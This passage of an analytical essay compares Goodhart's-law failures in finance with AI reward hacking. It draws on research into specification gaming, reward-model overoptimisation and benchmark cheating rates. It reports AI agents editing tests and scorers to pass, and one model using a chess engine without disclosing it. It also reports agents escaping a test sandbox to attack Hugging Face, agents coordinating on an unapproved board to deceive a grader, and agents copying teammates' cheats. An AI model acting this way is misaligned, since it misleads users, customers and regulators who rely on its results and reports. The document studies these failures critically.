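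*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to illustrate the behaviour in its title, of which the team had collected about 60 examples. The designer of the stacking task could also have required the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the blue one, but such conditions are easy to forget. In another example, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

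In these cases, the designer's specification is at fault, not the learning method. A better method can make the problem worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write J_proxy(π) for the average total reward that policy π earns under the proxy, and J_true(π) for what it earns under the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

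J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, but the robot gets a reward only for cleaning the attic.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
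| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

A robot that starts by doing nothing and learns to clean the attic increases both the proxy reward and the true reward. But the proxy is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic gains a point of proxy reward while the owner loses a point of true reward.

Suppose the robot gets a point for the attic and a point for the bedroom, but still nothing for the kitchen. Cleaning the attic now earns one point, and so does cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Skalse and colleagues show that this proxy is unhackable as long as the robot picks a set of rooms and always cleans those, because it never gives a worse choice of rooms a higher score than a better one.

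That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the bedroom and kitchen nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.8. If it switches to cleaning only the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. This happens because both cleaning jobs earn the same proxy reward, but the owner values cleaning the bedroom and kitchen twice as much as cleaning the attic. An occasional idle day therefore lowers the better job's average proxy reward below the attic's, while its average true reward stays higher.

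Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value. The first kind of proxy simplifies nothing, and a system can't learn anything from the second. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't change this result. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies that don't all lead to the same behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy of another kind.

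A hackable proxy is one that could go wrong, but training may never find the harmful change, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A robot trained to maximise the attic-and-bedroom reward would end up cleaning both rooms, which is worth at least 2 to the owner. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts even behaviours that would score very well on the true reward but that training would never come across. For example, they consider it very unlikely that a robot would solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

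Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined reward hacking as occurring when the policy that maximises a proxy has a lower true reward than a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The definition applies only to proxies that are correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the 2022 definition. The 2024 definition is also closer to what a designer wants to know, which is whether training will make the system worse.

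### Pushing a learned reward too far

Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore often train a reward model, a second AI model that predicts, sometimes wrongly, which of two answers a person would prefer. They train it on the same kind of paired comparisons that visitors make on Chatbot Arena.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a developer relies too heavily on a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then selected answers using a small model's scores and checked the quality of those answers with the large model.

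One method they studied is best-of-n selection. A language model writes n answers to a question, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the further the chosen answers tend to be from the model's usual ones. The researchers measured this distance, d, as the square root of a standard statistical quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n selection:

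d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

Choosing the best of 10 answers gives a distance of about 1.2. For 1,000 answers it is 2.4, and for 60,000 it is 3.2. The researchers found that true quality, measured from a starting point of zero, followed a simple curve:

true quality = d × (a − b × d)

Here a is the rate at which quality improves at first, and b is how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into the improvement. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

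| Distance d | a − b × d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 0.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = a ÷ (2b), or 5. By d = 10 the improvement is gone, although the reward model's own score would normally still be rising. These values of a and b are only for simple arithmetic. Reaching a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, and the experiments stopped at 60,000, so where quality fell in the experiments, it peaked much sooner. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

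Luck alone wouldn't make this curve fall. On Chatbot Arena, the highest-scoring of many variants looks better than it is, but it is still on average at least as good as the others. Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's errors were independent and followed a bell curve, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. The fall requires a different kind of error. One possible example is a reward model badly overrating strange answers that were rare in its training data and that only a long search finds.

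Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, d × (a − b × log d), and took a greater distance from the original model both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Many developers penalize a model for moving too far from the original. This penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, though the researchers warned that this finding could depend on their settings.

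Later studies have confirmed the rise and fall in other settings. Some newer training methods use people's preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for the length of answers, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

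Gao and colleagues had not found a neat rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained newer reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using questions from Chatbot Arena, and recorded the best true quality each could achieve. This rose with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that extra data helps less and less. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

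Their theory also implies that how far a developer should optimise depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. But their experiments, like those of 2022, used a large AI model in place of people. A real person's opinions may be less consistent and harder for a small model to learn.

### When other people rely on the score

The researchers who trained the robot arm could see that it wasn't stacking anything. They lost some time, changed the reward and tried again. A reward function used only in training is a private target, like the interview count in the employment office, so a failure mostly hurts the designer.

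Third parties can be misled when a developer shows them a result that the system has gamed. A company may rely on a programming test score to choose a model, and a regulator may rely on a safety evaluation to decide whether a model needs more restrictions. Users can also be misled without seeing a published score. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program and sees the automated tests pass will probably rely on the program. If the agent edited the tests to make them pass, the user may not find out until the program fails.

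The stake in the earlier model of gaming takes a different form for an AI model, which doesn't collect a bonus for a good evaluation. In training, the stake is the reward. After training, the developer has the stake, and the AI model mostly carries over habits that earned reward. The American standards agency NIST also connects training to gaming in its background to a study of cheating on evaluations, explaining that developers have to design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions.

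Some of these failures appear to affect users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automatic classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

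Gaming a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with the score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from what was meant to be an isolated environment. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and was not relying on the test's result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

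### How often current models cheat

Researchers usually say that a model cheats when it breaks the rules of a task or passes an automatic check without doing the work, whatever the model intends. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the scoring code. That November, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presented a set of programming problems in which an agent could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the test files. The paper used hidden extra tests, an AI judge and checks for changes to those files to detect cheating. The AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

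By 2026, government evaluators were finding cheating in their own tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers cybersecurity evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute. In some of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that an action might be against the rules and then took it anyway. The institute had not prompted any model to cheat. It used an AI monitor to review everything the models wrote and did, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST also found agents cheating on existing tests, including SWE-bench Verified, by obtaining information they wouldn't have had in the real situation the test was meant to imitate. Models had earlier seen answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, but these agents found them during the test.

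The broadest comparison so far is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model attempts ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a task. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using.

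| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be luck, but small differences mean little. According to Faisal, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8%. Someone whose work resembled that scenario would find the agent much less reliable than its score suggests.

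Businesses may well use the tracker to choose models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes this as one of the tracker's purposes, since most public safety data comes from developers. The tracker is therefore becoming a reference measure too, and developers will have a reason to do well on it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a milder version of the rating agencies' conflict of interest.

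Measured rates of gaming also depend heavily on how the evaluator words the task. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that the task would test "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never mentioned it in its final output. After Hoang added a definition of the model's own ability as what it could work out by its own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five further attempts. Five attempts are few, but the change is too large to dismiss. A model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability, though its failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

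Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or working out the answer from information stored near the task. It found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. In 72% of the cases of cheating, the model gave an explicit rationale in its written reasoning, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. In *When agents prefer hacking to failure*, agents given an impossible sorting task often cheated to pass the tests, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. A low rate of cheating on easy tasks may therefore be weak evidence of what a model will do when it can't succeed honestly.

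All these figures depend on someone noticing the cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) argues that both human reviewers and AI judges can be unreliable, so it plants loopholes in the tasks whose use a program can detect. This reliably counts how often agents use the planted loopholes, though an agent may find others. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* reports that none of the agents on its list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list. Models also often state in their reasoning that they may be in a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

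### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents in such teams copy one another's cheating. The study consisted of 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems with automatic checks and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

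| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, in the first round | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that the team's record showed as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 32% |

One explanation is that agents infer from an accepted cheat that their job is only to pass the tests. This probably accounts for some of the effect, but not all of it, because most agents also copied a cheat when Vaid changed only its label, from accepted to rejected. The 34% for cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected and the 33% in the first row come from different experiments, so their similarity doesn't show that rejection returned the agents to normal.

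In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If agents cheated independently, having them check one another would often catch a cheat. But when one agent's cheating makes another's more likely, they tend to fail together, as did the mortgage bonds that all depended on the same region's house prices.

### Whether gaming is unavoidable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that the cycle of designers closing loopholes and models finding new ones can't end, because some gaming is bound to remain whenever an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality. They adapt a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that employees with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easier to measure.

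The argument assumes that the work has several dimensions of quality, that the evaluation covers fewer than all of them, that the system responds to the evaluation and that its effort is limited. Further effort on any one dimension brings smaller and smaller gains. The system then divides its effort as if it gave each dimension the following weight:

weight if evaluated = λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

weight if not evaluated = (1 − λ) × w

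Here w is how much the designer cares about the dimension, and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. The dimensions left out of the evaluation always have the lowest weights relative to what the designer wants, so they get too little effort. Wang and Huang call this an equilibrium because the system has no reason to change how it divides its effort while the evaluation stays the same.

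Suppose a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between making a program work, which the tests measure, and making it easy to read, which they don't. The designer cares equally about both, so w is 1 for each, and r is 1 for the tests. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

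| λ | Effort on making it work | Effort on readability | Total quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 | None |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 | 23% |

The theorem shows that some distortion is unavoidable whenever λ is above zero, but not whether it is large enough to matter. At a λ of 0.1 nobody would notice it, while at 0.9 the program is almost unreadable.

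The claim that the result holds for every kind of evaluation is also too strong. Suppose the agent's reward is a single number that adds up how well the program works and how readable it is. The weights then match the designer's, and the agent splits its effort equally between the two. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, so most of quality remains uncontrolled. That confuses the number of scores with the number of qualities that affect them. An exam's total mark is one number, yet it falls if a student does badly on any question. Their proof requires an evaluation that completely ignores some dimension, which is a narrower condition than having fewer scores than dimensions.

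Nobody has a score that captures every aspect of a complicated task correctly, as the experiments with reward models show. Some distortion is therefore likely in most real work, but its size has to be measured. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They also accept that the argument fails if an evaluation covers everything that matters, which they think is possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

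The model describes neglect better than cheating. Its agent can only choose where to put honest effort, so a higher test score means that the program works better. The main theorem does not cover an agent that edits the tests. Wang and Huang discuss systems that weaken their own evaluation in a separate part of the paper, where they present their claims as conjectures.

They also predict that gaming would grow worse "without bound" as agents gained tools, because evaluation would fall further behind. Each tool adds at least one thing to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that affect each other. If every tool affects every other, five tools give 5 + 10 = 15 things to evaluate, and twenty give 20 + 190 = 210. An evaluator who can run three checks per tool would cover everything in the first case and less than a third in the second. But many of those 210 things may hardly matter, and a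 good evaluator would check the important ones first.

Experiments on cheating support parts of this argument. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models cheated more on harder tasks, which fits the idea that limited effort leads to shortcuts. But simple changes to the test environment that removed some opportunities to cheat cut the rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models completed just as many tasks. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. These reductions are consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some distortion will remain, but they are reasons to doubt that it will stay large. The paper containing the theorem reports no experiments of its own, but it proposes giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that the evaluation leaves out.

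## How far one explanation covers all the cases

Wang and Huang applied a theorem about human employees to AI agents. Such borrowing makes sense only if the cases have enough in common. At first sight, they share little except that someone gains when a number changes.

| Case | What the measure estimates | Agent's stake | What moving it costs | Who relies on it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
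| LIBOR | Banks' borrowing costs | Contracts tied to the rate, and the bank's reputation | Almost nothing, apart from the risk of punishment | Borrowers, lenders, cities | Slanted report |
| 4 p.m. currency fix | The market exchange rate | Profit on clients' orders | Trading at worsening prices | Index funds, pension funds | Costly trade |
| Simulated benchmark | The price of a security | 40 contracts tied to the benchmark | Losses on trades | Holders of the opposite contracts | Costly trade, found by training |
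| Betting records | A temperature, a front line, a missile strike | All-or-nothing bets | A heat source, or the risk of losing a job | Airports, insurers, readers of the news | Tampering, or pressure on the record-keeper |
| Credit scores and bond ratings | The chance of default | Income from selling loans and bonds | Often less than nothing, because checking costs money | Investors, bank regulators | Neglect of what is unmeasured |
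| Chatbot Arena | How good people find a model's answers | Sales and investment | Building and testing extra variants | Buyers, investors, officials | Selective publication |
| AI rewards and tests | How well a system does its task | Reward in training, then the developer's sales | Computing time | Users, customers, regulators | Search for loopholes |

The costs of gaming alone vary too much for one simple model. A currency dealer pays more for each further push on the exchange rate, as in the earlier model of stake and cost, but a LIBOR submitter could misstate a figure slightly for free, and a mortgage lender saved money by not checking borrowers. Lending also reverses the usual pattern, since the credit scores stayed the same while the loans behind them got worse.

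### A general theory of proxy failure

John and colleagues, who work in neuroscience, economics and biology, think a single mechanism causes all such failures. Their account has four parts: a goal, a "regulator" that pursues it, agents that the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy that determines which agents do well. The regulator can be an official body, a market, a peahen choosing a mate or a circuit in the brain.

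In 1902 French officials in Hanoi tried to reduce the number of rats by paying for dead ones, and later for tails alone. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps because people had released them to breed, and some residents began farming rats. The officials could hardly have paid for the reduction itself, since nobody could count the living rats, let alone work out which resident had reduced their number.

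John and colleagues argue that a proxy tends to drift from its goal when agents gain or lose according to the proxy and can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal equally well. Both conditions held in mortgage lending, where lenders profited from how a loan looked to investors and could neglect what investors didn't see. John and colleagues claim only that there is a pressure towards drift. Other forces may counter it, and a proxy that drifts somewhat can still be worth using.

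The theory covers biology only if natural selection counts as a kind of reward. An opossum can give birth to more young than she can feed, and one observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. The race seems to let the mother favour healthy offspring, with speed as a proxy for health. But a weak newborn that has put its growth into strong forearms can beat a healthier rival that developed evenly. In business, the Lincoln Electric company paid typists for each keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. Only the typists knew what they were doing, so the mechanism doesn't require intent and could also cover AI training.

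The account fits best when somebody is trying to steer the agent. The researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack blocks rewarded a proxy for that goal, and the arm found another way to raise the proxy. LIBOR and the betting records fit less well. Nobody who bet on the temperature in Paris was trying to make the city warmer, and the British Bankers' Association did not set up LIBOR to push interest rates up or down. But people could gain by moving these numbers without changing what the numbers described, and the numbers became less accurate as a result. The theory can cover such cases with a small change, if "goal" also means whatever the measure should estimate.

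A bigger difficulty is that John and colleagues rely most on competition at a higher level to limit gaming, and with reference measures this check is weak or missing. If a firm rewards its sales staff for the number of calls they make, they may keep the calls short and sell less, and the firm then has to change the scheme or risk bankruptcy. This works because the firm that chose the proxy bears the loss. A bank that tilted LIBOR gained at other people's expense, so competition, if anything, favoured it. John and colleagues do discuss harm to third parties, using climate change as an example of how profit fails as a proxy for welfare, but with a reference measure such harm is the usual result of gaming.

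The theory is also hard to test, because pressure can explain any failure and a strong enough constraint can explain any success. John and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed link between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like. Snider and Youle's narrower model of LIBOR predicted exactly where submissions would bunch, so the data could have proved it wrong. The general theory makes no predictions that specific, so it is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to forecast how badly a measure will fail.

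### What the commentators objected to

The journal published the theory together with comments from other researchers. One commentator objected that it uses human terms such as "goal" and "agent" for things that have no intentions, and that whether something counts as a failure depends on whose side one takes. For example, a drug that ruins an addict's life is a success for the brain's reward system. The commentator suggested using terms from control engineering instead. John and colleagues replied that an engineer's "target state" is a goal under another name, and that a general account has to include people, who do have goals. They also gave up the idea that a system has one correct goal, since the same proxy can fail at one level and succeed at another.

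The complaint matters less for most reference measures, because their accuracy can be judged against what they describe. A thermometer reading of 21.9°C is wrong if the air was at 17°C, regardless of what anyone wanted. The complaint is stronger for Chatbot Arena, where people disagree about what makes an answer good, and for LIBOR, where the banks were asked a hypothetical question.

Another commentator noted that people use proxies all the time without spoiling them. For example, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger can often do well by picking the name they recognise, and repeated use doesn't make this method less accurate. The commentator suggested that such rules of thumb work when the parties' goals are aligned. John and colleagues were unsure whether the example belonged in their framework. The example seems to show a limit of the theory more than it refutes it, since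 no city gains from the guess. Similarly, people had little to gain from tampering with the Paris thermometer until they could bet on its readings.

A third objection was that outsiders can exploit a proxy too. Academics and their employers use a journal's impact factor, which is based on citations, as a sign of quality. Commercial publishers have used its importance to earn profit margins of 20% to 40% while apparently contributing little to science. In reply, John and colleagues separated "closed" failures, where rewarding a proxy makes it worse, from "open" ones, where something outside the system makes it a poor proxy. They consider the distinction important because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to make a closed one worse.

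The Paris case seems to fit both sides of the distinction. The failure looks open for the weather service, because the interference came from outside. It looks closed for the betting market, because the reward for a high reading probably caused the interference. Advice to rely more on the thermometer would therefore be reasonable for pilots but disastrous for gamblers, although both use the same reading.

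### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Where John and colleagues look for one mechanism, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four, which they say often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get good players on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest kind of failure to correct, because Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining evidence with prior knowledge, shows how much to lower an extreme score. Anyone who knew how many variants a company had tested on Chatbot Arena, and how large the errors were, could make this correction.

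In extremal failure, the proxy works in the normal range and breaks down outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, so its highest readings are a poor guide to storm damage. The reward-model experiments seem to be an example, since answers improved and then got worse as selection became more intense.

The size of the rare errors may determine which of these two patterns appears. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if huge errors are more common than hugely good results, higher scores near the top go with lower values of the goal, because the very highest scores come mostly from huge errors.

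Causal failure happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and so changes how the measure relates to the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favour long answers. Length and quality go together in the training data because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Choosing answers for their length then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

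Adversarial failure requires an agent with different aims. Sometimes the agent exploits a measure that others already use. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the reward gives the agent a motive, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

| Case | Closest kind | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | Adversarial | Nobody was selecting banks for high or low figures |
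| 4 p.m. currency fix | Adversarial | Honest hedging moved the fix as well |
| Simulated benchmark | Adversarial | The program did what its reward asked |
| Betting records | Adversarial | The record-keeper had offered no reward |
| Credit scores and bond ratings | Adversarial, partly causal | Lenders changed the loans, not the scores |
| Chatbot Arena | Regressional | Developers chose which score to keep |
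| AI rewards and tests | Extremal or causal, and adversarial when an agent edits its tests | Developers may gain from the inflated score |

"Adversarial" appears in six of the seven rows, so it is a less useful label than the others. It identifies who causes the failure, while the other three describe how the measure diverges from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant recognise the overlap, since the adversaries they describe work by worsening one of the other kinds of failure. For example, a developer who tests 27 variants is exploiting regressional error.

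Lending almost fits the cobra effect. In the standard version, an agent finds something that stayed constant in the old data and changes it to raise the measure. Lenders' care had also stayed constant in the old data, but lenders reduced it to save money, not to raise credit scores.

The scheme also leaves out third parties, since it describes only one party that relies on a measure and one agent who responds. A later post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, calls the adversarial categories incomplete and too focused on that pair. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) proposes further categories for systems with several parties. One of them is input spoofing, a term that fits holding a heat source near a thermometer.

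The classification is partly out of date. Agents now edit the tests that score them, so developers can no longer assume that an AI system's errors are passive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because their models were not capable of such strategies, but they warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were.

### Why third parties can't subtract the gaming

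When people are known to game a number, an investor comparing credit scores or a company comparing AI models can discount it. A borrower who owes LIBOR plus 2% can't, because the contract uses the published rate even if the borrower suspects it was gamed. *Muddled Information* (2019), by the economists Frankel and Kartik, shows why discounting may not recover much of the information lost to gaming.

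In their model, people differ in their natural level, which the measure would show if nobody had a reason to influence it, and in their gaming ability. As more depends on the measure, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural levels.

Suppose two borrowers would naturally score 650 and 690. If both add 20 points by gaming the measure, they score 670 and 710, and a lender who knows this can subtract 20 from each. Now suppose the first borrower adds 40 points and the second adds none. Both score 690, so no single discount can separate them. Subtracting the average gain, still 20 points, gives 670 for both, which is too high for the first and too low for the second.

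A simple version of the model puts numbers on the loss:

measure = true value + w × gaming skill

Here w is how much rides on the measure. Suppose true value and gaming skill both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and are unrelated. The true values then contribute 1 to the variance of the measure and gaming contributes w², so the share that carries information about the true value is:

informative share = 1 ÷ (1 + w²)

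A reader's best guess at the true value is the measure multiplied by this share.

| w | Variance of the measure | Informative share | Best guess if the measure is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When w is 2, readers who know the formula are right on average, but they can barely tell a good borrower from a bad one. They also discount borrowers who have gamed nothing, treating an honest borrower with a true value of 2 as a 0.4.

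Unequal skill at gaming does this damage only if it is not closely tied to quality. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, point out that no information need be lost if better candidates also find it easier to raise the measure. Gaming then widens the gaps between scores but keeps the candidates in the same order. "Skill" can also include willingness to game, so the model covers differences in scruples as well as technique.

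If the reward for gaming comes from readers' own decisions, readers at least weaken the incentive to game when they discount the measure. Suppose that when readers give the measure a weight of 1, half of its variation is informative and the rest comes from gaming. Readers then cut the weight to 0.5. Agents game less in response, and the informative share rises to 0.8, so readers raise the weight again. The weight and the share both settle at about 0.68, which leaves nearly a third of the variation coming from gaming.

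Third parties often can't weaken an agent's incentive to game a measure by trusting it less. A city that distrusted LIBOR didn't reduce a trader's stake in the rate, which came from the trader's own contracts. The city also couldn't use those contracts to estimate the distortion, because banks kept them secret and traders pushed the rate in different directions on different days. A buyer reading Chatbot Arena has a similar problem, because companies don't have to disclose how many model variants they tried.

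*Muddled Information* also shows that letting new observers see what people do can make that information worse for those who already rely on it. This result comes closer to explaining the Paris thermometer than either the general theory or the four kinds of failure. The thermometer became less reliable for pilots once a betting site began to use its readings.

### How well the parallel between finance and AI holds

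The incentives in the two fields are very similar. In both, an agent gains when a number rises and can often raise the number more easily than the thing it describes. The simulated market at Michigan comes close to a direct test of this similarity, since a hand-written manipulator and a trained one with the same kind of stake produced the same pattern of gains and losses.

The examples are less alike in intent. The legal cases against LIBOR submitters and currency dealers depended on what people believed or planned, whereas a robot arm that flips a block has no beliefs about the rules. The difference is less clear for language models, since some have written that an action might break the rules and then taken it. But someone who relies on the measure suffers the same harm with or without intent, so the difference matters mainly for assigning blame and proving a case.

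Punishment also affects traders and AI models differently. A trader who hears that a colleague has gone to prison may stop before anyone investigates them. This fear may explain why signs of LIBOR manipulation faded as investigations grew. An AI model has no savings or career to lose. A penalty in training changes the model itself, and may only teach it to hide its gaming. The companies that build and sell models do have money and reputations at stake, so fines could deter them much as they deter banks.

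The largest practical difference may be how easily an agent can keep trying. A currency dealer has one 4 p.m. fix a day and can lose money on it. In the reward-model experiments, the researchers could choose among 60,000 answers to a question, and a system in training can fail thousands of times with little consequence. Such a search will find loopholes that no trader would have the patience to look for, and every copy of the trained system can then use them. The earlier model, with its rising costs, poorly describes a loophole that is hard to find but takes almost no effort to reuse.

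Unlike financial authorities, AI designers can also rewrite a reward, retrain the system and run it again in the same situation. Nobody can retrain a bank's traders, and replacing LIBOR took more than a decade after the scandal because so many contracts named it. But this advantage shrinks when a score becomes public. Developers kept quoting SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI gave it up, and no single company could decide for the rest. That was still much faster than replacing LIBOR, probably because few contracts depended on the score.

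The best argument for treating finance and AI as one problem is that people who design AI tests could otherwise repeat mistakes already made in finance. Anyone who had studied bond ratings would have known to ask who pays Arena and how developers choose the models they release. The arithmetic is also the same, because the effect of choosing the best of many noisy scores and the loss from unequal gaming do not depend on whether the agent is a bank or a program.

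A single explanation for all the cases can suggest that a single fix would work for all of them, which the cases don't support. It can also hide the facts needed to fix each one. More votes would remove the luck from a Chatbot Arena score but wouldn't correct a false temperature reading. Prosecuting submitters may have made LIBOR submissions more honest, but that isn't evidence that penalties in training will make a model more honest. Credit scores failed investors even though they were accurate, because lenders stopped looking at everything else, so protection against tampering wouldn't have helped.

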